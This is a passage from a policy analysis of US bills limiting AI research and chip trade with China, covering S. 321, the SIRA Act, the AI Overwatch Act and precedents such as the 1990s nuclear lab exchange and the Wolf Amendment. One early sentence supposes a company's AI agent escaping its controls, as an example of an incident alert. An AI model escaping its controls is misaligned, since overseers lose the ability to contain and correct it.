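Publishing the results is the hardest case to judge. A transfer would be unlawful only if the information went "directly" to a Chinese entity, and a paper on a public website arguably doesn't. Writing the paper with the Chinese team would still be collaboration, and each draft sent to them would be a transfer. The export ban could cover even a paper that the Americans wrote alone, because a paper is a copyrighted work and this one might help someone build AI. Gupta and Reddie argue that public code would count as an export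 once a Chinese entity downloaded it. Current export rules exempt published material, and the Commerce Department could include the same exemption in its regulations under the bill, but the bill doesn't require it to.

The transfer clause could also interfere with incident alerts, because an engineer who told Chinese officials how her company's AI agent had escaped its controls might well be passing on information about AI research.

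### Hawley's case, and the case against him

Hawley argued that any money or data reaching Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States, and he wanted to respond by "cutting China off from American ingenuity." He gave no evidence for this claim in his press release beyond DeepSeek's success. A better argument for such a wide ban is that officials wouldn't have to prove which Chinese laboratories work with the army. A blacklist always misses some of them, and a blacklisted laboratory can act through an institution that isn't on the list.

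Gupta and Reddie are both at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gupta has worked for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and advised the FBI on AI. They accept that China's military use of AI is a legitimate concern, but object mainly that American AI already contains a great deal of Chinese work. PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, includes code from engineers at Chinese institutions, as do NumPy and vLLM, two other widely used tools. American companies would have to find and remove that code, but they and the government still struggle to trace where their software comes from.

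Gupta and Reddie also think that cutting ties would help China build a separate system. Chinese developers have put their effort into MindSpore, a rival to PyTorch that works especially well with Huawei's chips. Gupta and Reddie argue that users of every chip could have benefited if those developers had improved PyTorch instead. This is plausible, but American export controls have already given China a strong reason to develop software for its own chips, and that reason would remain whether or not S. 321 passed.

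They report that 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author while only 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. This is weak evidence, because the same joint papers appear in both percentages. If the two counts cover the same journals and conferences, the gap means only that China publishes almost twice as many papers. The 19 percent figure still suggests that the research ban would affect nearly a fifth of American AI publications.

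Their last objection is that the bill would be hard to enforce, because the Justice and Commerce department teams that would police it are very small and the government lacks people who understand AI. Even with weak enforcement, universities might end joint research to avoid the risk of fines of up to $100 million.

Gupta and Reddie predicted that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without heavy changes. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a page on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, showed no cosponsors and no action since the day Hawley introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Jim Banks, who is just as hawkish on China and has written his own research bill, had not joined him. Hawley apparently found no ally for a total ban, but this is weaker evidence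 of opposition than a defeat would be, since no senator has had to vote on the bill and some may like its aim but dislike the text.

### Narrower bills on research, software and copying

Most of the other bills restrict what the federal government pays for or uses, and leave private researchers alone.

| Bill | What it would forbid | Backers | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321 (January 2025) | Nearly all AI trade and research with Chinese institutions | Hawley, a Republican | Senate Judiciary Committee |
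| No Adversarial AI Act (June 2025) | Federal use of AI from China and other adversaries | John Moolenaar, a Republican, with cosponsors from both parties | House Oversight Committee |
| SAFE Research Act (2025) | Federal grants to researchers with ties to "hostile foreign entities" | House Republicans | Passed the House in the defense bill; negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (April 2026) | Extracting key features of closed American models | A majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Committee approval, April 22, 2026 |
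| SIRA Act (May 2026) | Spending federal research awards on work with blacklisted institutions | Banks and Moolenaar, both Republicans | Committees in both chambers; offered as a defense bill amendment in June 2026 |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act (October 2026) | Chinese open-weight models on government devices | Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican | House Oversight Committee |

The SAFE Research Act came closest to stopping joint research. House Republicans put it in their version of the fiscal year 2026 defense bill, which passed on party lines. It would have applied to every federal research agency. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) describes the act's five-year lookback, under which a researcher could have lost support over a collaboration that was allowed when it took place. The scientist in the California example could have lawfully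 done the joint test with private money and then become ineligible for federal grants.

More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the measure, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Two associations of research universities argued that the Defense Department's practice of judging each project separately was better than the measure, because some joint projects show where China is already ahead. According to AIP, they also told negotiators that agencies were losing the staff who would have to apply the new rules.

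The House had included the research ban in its version of the must-pass defense bill, but the Senate's version did not contain it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. House Armed Services Committee Democrats called the ban "harmful" and welcomed the decision. The House passed the final bill by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025, according to AAMC's *House Passes NDAA Conference Agreement*.

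Banks and Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the SIRA Act. Banks's Senate version, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with an institution on a US government blacklist, or with anyone associated with such an institution. Collaboration includes writing papers together, sharing data and jointly supervising students. The law firm Choate, in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), calls this a significant expansion of current law because it covers such routine activities.

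The SIRA Act would still leave far more room for a joint safety test than S. 321. The California laboratory could run the test with private money, or with federal money if the Chinese university was not on any blacklist. An agency could also waive the ban for a clearly defined scientific or national security purpose that needed the collaboration, provided it notified Congress within 30 days. The bill appears not to cover federal testers paid from their agency's own budget, since it applies only to people working under research awards.

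Moolenaar also offered the measure as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, as NAICU's *Washington Update* reported in June. The amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), refers to material that is "lawfully and publicly available," apparently to spare researchers who use only what anyone can read. That would leave published test results at much less legal risk than Hawley's bill would.

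In October his committee was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act. The committee released more than 700 pages of investigative records from the National Science Foundation's inspector general, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*. Many of the cases involve scientists who hid jobs or pay from Chinese institutions. These are real abuses, but they make a better case for enforcing disclosure rules than for banning projects that both sides have declared.

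### Restrictions already in force

Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) that the SIRA Act would turn the administration's actions into law. The Defense Department cannot fund research at any institution that works with Chinese universities on its "1286 list," named after a section of the 2019 defense act. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* reports that the department audited 30 American universities in 2026, and that they took more than 80 steps to end foreign relationships. Some of those relationships were with institutions that were not on the list. A university that fears for its Pentagon grants may therefore turn down a joint AI test even if it is legal.

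The list could soon grow, because in October Moolenaar asked the department to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories, some of them working on AI. One is Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose business school has the chief executives of Nvidia and Apple on its advisory board, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. If the department agrees and the SIRA Act passes, the added institutions would be off limits for research awards from every federal agency, because the act incorporates the 1286 list.

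The executive branch has also acted first on Chinese software. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with them. It made the order public in October. China's foreign ministry protested, Boston 25 News reported, but AI was still expected to be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in November.

Under the No Adversarial AI Act, a federal council would list all AI developed by foreign adversaries, according to the text in congress.wiki's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) shows that Moolenaar's cosponsors include Republican Darin LaHood and Democrat Ritchie Torres. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, a year after its introduction, according to wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

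MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer and LaLota's CHINA FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model's internal parameters. Neither this bill nor the No Adversarial AI Act targets joint research. But unless the final text exempts testing, federal evaluators could not run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, which would make an exchange of testing methods with Beijing much less valuable.

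On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called for similar bans covering federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their investigators found Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The two chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay to remove it. The investigators also concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so a ban that covered private companies would cost them more than a ban limited to agencies.

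H.R. 8283, the bill on copying, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technical features of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A test that the developer has agreed to is very different from extraction, but a Chinese team that puts thousands of questions to a closed model will produce much the same traffic as one that is copying it. A joint project would therefore need a clear record of the developer's permission.

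Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities. Bans on Chinese software in government have Democratic sponsors and could return quickly. A ban on research ties has worse prospects, since its supporters are mostly Republicans and House Democrats were glad when the last one was dropped.

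## How chip restrictions got into the annual defense bill

Congress has come much closer to restricting chip sales to China than to banning joint research. In 2025 it dropped a measure that would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones. By December 3, 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include three tougher measures in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

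As of December 4, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. People who described the private talks anonymously told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little and that the package could appear within days. Until it does, the earlier versions are the best guide to what the acts would do, and those versions differ on how much say Congress would get.

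### Nvidia's victory in 2025

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it with White House backing, and the measure was dropped from the defense bill. Trump signed the bill without it on December 18, 2025, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him. Huang told Banks he didn't recall calling the measure "detrimental" to the United States, though he had done so during a visit to Congress in 2025.

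Banks got part of what he wanted through regulation. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reproduces his office's account, says the Commerce Department built the core principles of GAIN AI into a chip export rule published in January 2026. But the department can rewrite a rule without asking Congress, so Banks still wanted a statute.

### From the H200 decision to the Senate's bill

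The rule was necessary because Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Republicans mostly defended him in public, but sources told Axios (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026) that several Republican members and aides in both chambers were privately unhappy.

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did both within a month. When Fox News asked him to describe the White House's reasoning, he answered "Dominate" (*Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*). He said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had privately explained to him how the sales would widen America's lead. On December 18, the day Trump signed the defense bill without GAIN AI, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The official text, U.S. Congress'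 *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025), lists six other sponsors, all Republicans.

Democrats objected more openly. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler to demand the license records. They cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, according to Meeks's office, requires the Commerce Department to give such records to the chairman or senior minority member of the committees in charge. They also argued that the sales contradicted the act's stated policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that they cited the Justice Department's recent description of H200 chips as "integral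 to modern military applications." Their reading of the policy is reasonable, but a statement of policy leaves each license decision to the administration, which had decided to allow the sales.

The January rule allowed the sales only if the Chinese buyer had procedures for screening its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). These conditions did not reassure Mast, and on January 21 his committee approved AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2, even though the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House (Roll Call, 2026).

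Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30. AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, including Warren. By mid-July Banks had put it into the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense bill, and by early November the Senate's version contained all three chip measures.

The full Senate had little to do with adding the chip measures. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill in July because of its cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 to 206, with only six Democrats in favor, MeriTalk reported. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, when the Senate's was still the one its committee had approved. A few committee members and negotiators were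 therefore responsible for including the chip measures, just as they had been for removing GAIN AI.

### What the three acts would do

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either that advanced AI chips sent abroad have location tracking or that the seller monitor the inventory, so that officials could notice when chips go missing. Its House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

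The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The most important ones come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which Congress cannot regulate as easily as an American company. Under the act, US officials would first negotiate with the allied governments. The administration would then have to apply American controls to the foreign companies anyway, on grounds such as their machines containing American parts. An earlier draft forbade these companies to service restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, negotiators softened this to require American permission instead.

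AI Overwatch, which covers the chips themselves, is the act that most affects cooperation offers. Its fullest published version is an amendment that Mast offered to the House defense bill in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment differs from the Senate version described in a July summary from Banks's office.

| Subject | Mast's House text, June 2026 | Banks's summary of the Senate text, July 2026 |
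|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell | No licenses, with no end date | No exports for 18 months |
| Less advanced AI chips, such as the H200 | License only after 30 days' notice to Congress and several certifications | License only after certifications to Congress |
| Vote by Congress against a single export | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Licenses already granted | Canceled | Not mentioned |
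| Blanket licenses for many exports at once | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Mast's text sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance," a measure that combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Data-center chips that score 21,000 or more would be off limits. The H200 falls below that limit, while Blackwell, one generation newer, falls above it. A lower limit of 4,800 would apply to any chip first sold after January 1, 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new, slower chip for the Chinese market, as it has done before.

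For the chips that remain, Commerce would have to send two committees a copy of each proposed license, with the number of chips and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify four things: that the buyer has not supported and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities; that American customers will not face a shortage; that the export will not reduce the American lead over China in total computing power; and that it will not harm national security. If Congress passed a joint resolution against the export within 30 days, Commerce could not issue the license. The period would double to 60 days in summer, when members are usually away.

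Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) points out, and that record gives little reason to expect it to stop many exports. A president who wanted a sale would veto a resolution blocking it. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them all, and the Senate failed to override him.

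Mast's 30-day deadline would make it even harder for Congress to block a license. His section on licenses sets no fast procedure for the resolution, so 41 senators could use up the 30 days by refusing to end debate. If the resolution reached the president, he could wait up to ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it, and Congress would have to override him in whatever time was left.

The certifications would probably restrain an administration more than the threat of a vote would. Officials would have to sign claims about particular Chinese buyers and attach the supporting analysis. If the Director of National Intelligence disagreed with the technical assessment, the committees could receive that view too. An administration determined to sell could still sign the certifications, but the next Congress would have a record to investigate.

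Mast's text would also halt all sales until two weeks after Commerce delivered an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for winning the race with China. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed the sales could prolong the halt by delaying it.

The versions differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. The House committee's January bill set a minimum of two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised text with a permanent ban, while Eastland's report on the deal gives at least 18 months. If the final version follows Banks's, Congress may receive certifications but have no special procedure for voting on a particular export.

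### An offer of computing power under AI Overwatch

Training and testing advanced AI takes large numbers of chips, so a president might offer China computing power in exchange for safety concessions. Suppose that in 2028 the White House wants to send 10,000 American chips to a laboratory in Shanghai where scientists from both countries would test models for dangerous abilities. In return, China would let the Americans test Chinese models there.

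Under Mast's text, the White House could offer only very weak chips or chips already on sale before 2026. The Commerce Department could not change the limits in time, because the text freezes them until two years after the department delivers the victory strategy. Putting an American institute in charge of the laboratory would not exempt it, since the rules cover any organization located in China.

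The department would then have to certify that the laboratory would never support China's cyber capabilities, even indirectly. That would be difficult because a laboratory that tests how well AI systems can hack computers will learn a good deal about hacking. Chinese law also obliges organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and the department would have to explain how its license conditions dealt with that. Every chip in Shanghai adds to China's total computing power, so for the certification on computing power, officials would have to argue that 10,000 chips were too few to matter. Mast's text makes no exception for joint safety work, so Commerce would have to judge the laboratory by the same tests as a sale to Tencent.

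It would be safer for the United States to keep the chips and let the Chinese scientists use them over the internet, because American engineers could see what ran on them and switch them off. Mast's June text regulated exports and transfers and did not forbid this. But Mast said that in November the White House added provisions to AI Overwatch against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Depending on the final wording, these provisions might make a shared facility in a neutral country illegal. Access to a data center in the United States may still be possible.

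### What changed in the autumn of 2026

The H200 sales had given members a specific policy to oppose instead of a general worry, but for months they knew little about its scale. In July 2026 Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China so far, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. On November 19 Mast used his powers under the 2018 export law to publish the license data, which showed that the department had been willing to allow more than Kessler's statement suggested.

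Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and other sellers asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and Commerce approved 879,868, or about a quarter. In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur quotes the committee's statement and stresses that the orders were approved but still marked as not shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support the Chinese military. Nvidia replied that its licenses came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Kessler was speaking of deliveries, so his statement and Mast's figures can both be true.

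By then Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and one of Nvidia's major customers, faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China.

The espionage claim remains an allegation. China's foreign ministry called it unfounded and said it was meant to smear Beijing, The Korea Times reported. The usefulness of the Chip Security Act does not depend on whether the claim is true. Smuggling is a separate question, and the evidence for it is better. Huang has conceded that some Nvidia chips reached China, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23. The Times reported that the department's agents had investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

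In Congress, however, the two stories reinforced each other. Banks and Warren cited the scandal in a joint appeal to keep AI Overwatch in the defense bill. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, cited Megaspeed to argue for his Match Act, although it covers chipmaking machines and would have done nothing about Megaspeed.

Democrats gave the chip measures leverage that GAIN AI had lacked. Days after his party won the midterms, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he strongly supported the chip provisions in the Senate's version and would work to keep them. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, also backed adding restrictions. Democrats had already shown their influence over the package by blocking the Senate's defense bill once that year. Republicans who wanted to drop the chip measures also knew that Democrats would control both chambers from January and could write their own restrictions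 then.

The White House, which had helped Nvidia fight GAIN AI in 2025, also changed its approach in 2026. It supplied wording for AI Overwatch and technical comments on the Match Act, though it had endorsed neither as of early November. The sponsors had made this easier. Banks presented AI Overwatch as writing Trump's own ban on the best chips into law, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace on December 3 that he expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. He gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

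### Lost sales, Chinese chips and tracking

Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in China. The immediate cost of the acts to Nvidia looks modest, because the company has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland reports, however, that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China and nearby from less advanced chips in the three months to October, and the 3.4 million chips in the license applications suggest that it could earn far more if Washington let it. When Trump approved the H200 sales, the Pennsylvania Democrat John Fetterman asked whether the world's most valuable company really needed them. That is a fair question about Nvidia, but it does not address the harm to ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026 and would lose sales under a law its own government did not pass.

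Critics of chip controls also warn that Chinese companies will buy and improve Chinese chips if they can't buy American ones. Mast's text would require Commerce to determine whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American designs, so the sponsors evidently consider this unsettled, even though sales would stop before the department reported. In their public reply, after a classified briefing in April, Mast and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026), said that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened the American advantage, but the public can't check the evidence. The Match Act offers a better answer, because Chinese factories will struggle to replace Nvidia's chips if they can't buy the machines to make them. But it depends on Dutch and Japanese companies obeying, and Beijing has repeatedly condemned all three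 bills as turning trade and technology into weapons.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US auditors where the processors are. Nvidia can hardly keep arguing that tracking may be impossible, though the announcement doesn't prove that the software would work against a smuggler who tried to fool it.

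Mast grants that Congress normally should not tell chip companies where to sell. In a speech to The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican group, he justified an exception by saying that these chips are not for "kids playing Halo on Xbox." When his committee approved the Chip Security Act, he said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that AI chips already shape battlefields and decisions about nuclear weapons, and that it would be "nonsensical" to give China any capability or advantage in them. Someone who believes that will object to lending chips to a joint safety laboratory as much as to selling them.

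### A president more willing to sell than Congress

For most of 2026, hawks in Congress had little effect on the president's dealings with Beijing, although they are usually described as a limit on presidents who want such dealings. Neither the Democrats' letter nor the 42–2 vote in Mast's committee stopped the Commerce Department from approving licenses.

Political pressure had some effect before any law passed. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, it blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

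A president who wants to offer China chips for the sake of safety could use the same licensing power, as long as no statute prevents it and his party tolerates the offer as Republicans tolerated the H200 sales. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, that president will face rules that Congress wrote to stop commercial sales. If the defense bill fails, the sponsors of the three acts will have to start again in January, with Jeffries as Speaker.

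## How Congress restricted earlier technical cooperation with China

Congress limited technical work with China long before anyone proposed cooperating on AI. In 1998 it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. The next year, an exchange between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories ended after a House committee concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. Since 2011, a clause in the annual spending laws has kept NASA from working one-to-one with China. The oldest arrangement, a general science agreement signed in 1979, continues in a narrower form.

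### An exchange on guarding nuclear material

The laboratory exchange is the closest precedent for sharing safety methods for a dangerous technology with China. Hecker (2026), who helped found the exchange, describes it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In the early 1990s American scientists were helping Russia guard its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and Hecker feared that China's might be at risk too. On his first visit to China, in March 1994, he found safety and security at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing "lax or non-existent." He and his colleagues also suspected that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe, and that the warheads were not designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional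 explosive went off by accident.

Chinese specialists had already asked for help in 1982 with the electronic locks that prevent an unauthorized detonation. They asked Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director visiting their test site as a private citizen. The United States had given the Soviet Union the basic designs of such locks two decades earlier, but the Energy Department refused to help China, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted.

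The formal exchange began in July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Energy Department to have its three weapons laboratories work with their Chinese counterparts. Hecker wanted to start with basic research to build trust and later move to the safety of warheads. The State Department confined the program to arms control and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. No American money went to China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), an account by the manager of China programs at Sandia, one of the three laboratories. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

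The largest project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998. The Chinese side supplied a vault-like room, nuclear material and instruments for measuring the material without damaging it. The Americans brought sensors to detect intruders, a computer display for entries and alarms, and software to keep track of the stock. Chinese officials could see how the parts worked together to alert guards when someone entered and help accountants notice if anything was missing. The demonstration did not require either side to explain how a bomb works.

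Both governments limited their cooperation. The Energy Department would not let Chinese weapons scientists visit the Nevada test site. China's test-site institute declined a joint seismic experiment because the data might reveal the power of its past nuclear tests, Prindle reports. The Chinese had reason to be careful. When they let five Americans visit their own test site in 1990, three of them worked on foreign intelligence analysis, according to Hecker. American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely, according to AFSA, the association of American diplomats.

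The exchange gave the US government information as well as making China's nuclear stocks safer. The US embassy called a 1997 workshop on export controls the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear program. But the Commerce Department put the partner Chinese academy on its export blacklist in 1997, while the Energy Department was running joint projects with it. *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*, a report by the news agency IANS, is the source for the blacklisting date.

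### The Cox Committee

The investigation that ended the exchange began in 1998, when the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles while having satellites launched there. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given documents to the CIA showing that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead.

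Cox's committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and it alleged that secrets had passed to China through the laboratory exchange. It finished the classified version of its report in January 1999. In March The New York Times reported on suspected spying at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, although Hecker calls his security violations "egregious."

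A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage that April. It agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons program. But it thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted the government to weigh the benefits of contacts between the laboratories before ending them. Hecker is not a neutral witness, because he had run the laboratory under suspicion, but the panel's findings support him on the main points.

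The dates also make it less likely that the formal exchange was to blame. The informant's documents reached the CIA in 1995, a year before the first workshops and two years before the first joint projects. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out because Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s. The espionage charge was separate from the charge against the exchange and was supported by much better evidence.

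In Hecker's account, Beijing broke off contact with the laboratories, while American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged such contact. Cox's committee made the program so embarrassing to both governments that neither would defend it, though the committee could not have ended the exchange by itself.

In late 2003 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to propose restarting cooperation. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted the letter to state that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial." Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial." Hecker's Chinese contacts told him the general insisted on the wording because people in China had also believed the Cox report and now thought their celebrated bomb designers had copied from the Americans. Barack Obama supported resuming the exchange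 when he ran for president, but his administration also declined to put that statement in writing.

### What survived the Cox report

Work with China's civilian nuclear agencies recovered within a few years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never stopped cooperating on reactor safety. In 2005 American laboratories held a second demonstration of nuclear security equipment, this time without the Chinese weapons academy. They also helped China protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training center in Beijing, according to Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*. The center opened in 2016.

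Cooperation did less to secure China's military stocks of nuclear material, which had worried Hecker most. He thinks China's weapons laboratories learned better practices from the civilian institute but admits Americans can't be sure how much they adopted. Zhang, a nuclear researcher at Harvard, called the lack of direct cooperation on military material a critical gap. China's weapons institutes kept working with Russia's, mostly on weapons-related science, but Hecker found little sign that they discussed nuclear security.

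Private experts and groups could meet people whom officials could not. After Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, he organized workshops on nuclear terrorism with scientists from the weapons academy's Beijing institute. American foundations paid for the workshops. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, has also held talks with Chinese organizations about protecting new kinds of reactors. Private groups can share ideas at such meetings, but they can't install equipment in a Chinese weapons plant.

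The satellite affair also led Congress in 1998 to use the defense bill to classify commercial communications satellites as munitions, which put them under the same export rules as fighter jets. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the rule, wrote in Townhall, a conservative outlet, that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform it. By then the Defense and State departments had concluded that the rule was harming American industry and national security, but they couldn't change the statute themselves. Meanwhile, foreign companies advertised satellites without American parts. Tiahrt was arguing against the three chip measures in this year's defense bill, so he dwells on the harm the rule did and says little about what it kept from China. Even so, his example shows that a restriction in a statute can last for years after the agencies that apply it come to oppose it.

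### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the budgets of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses and wanted Congress to approve any such work first, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*. The technology site Softpedia traced the dispute to NASA officials' visits to Chinese space facilities in 2010.

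In April 2011 Wolf added a clause to the law that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year. The clause, reprinted in full in the Justice Department's legal opinion *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), barred NASA and the science office from using the law's money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies through a policy, program, order or contract. They could not even plan such work unless a later law specifically authorized it. NASA also could not spend money to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

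The science office ignored the ban within three weeks of its enactment. On May 6, 2011, its director, John Holdren, met China's science minister in Washington for a dialogue on innovation policy. Two days later the office hosted a dinner for six Chinese guests, and on May 9 and 10 Holdren spoke about climate science and other topics at a larger meeting run by the State and Treasury departments. The office put its total costs at about $3,500 for the dinner and nine employees' time.

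One aim of the innovation dialogue was to persuade China to drop rules on government purchasing and intellectual property that hurt American companies. Wolf's ban therefore covered meetings where the United States was pressing China to change its policies, as well as those where it was helping China. The day after the meetings ended, Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the meetings were legal.

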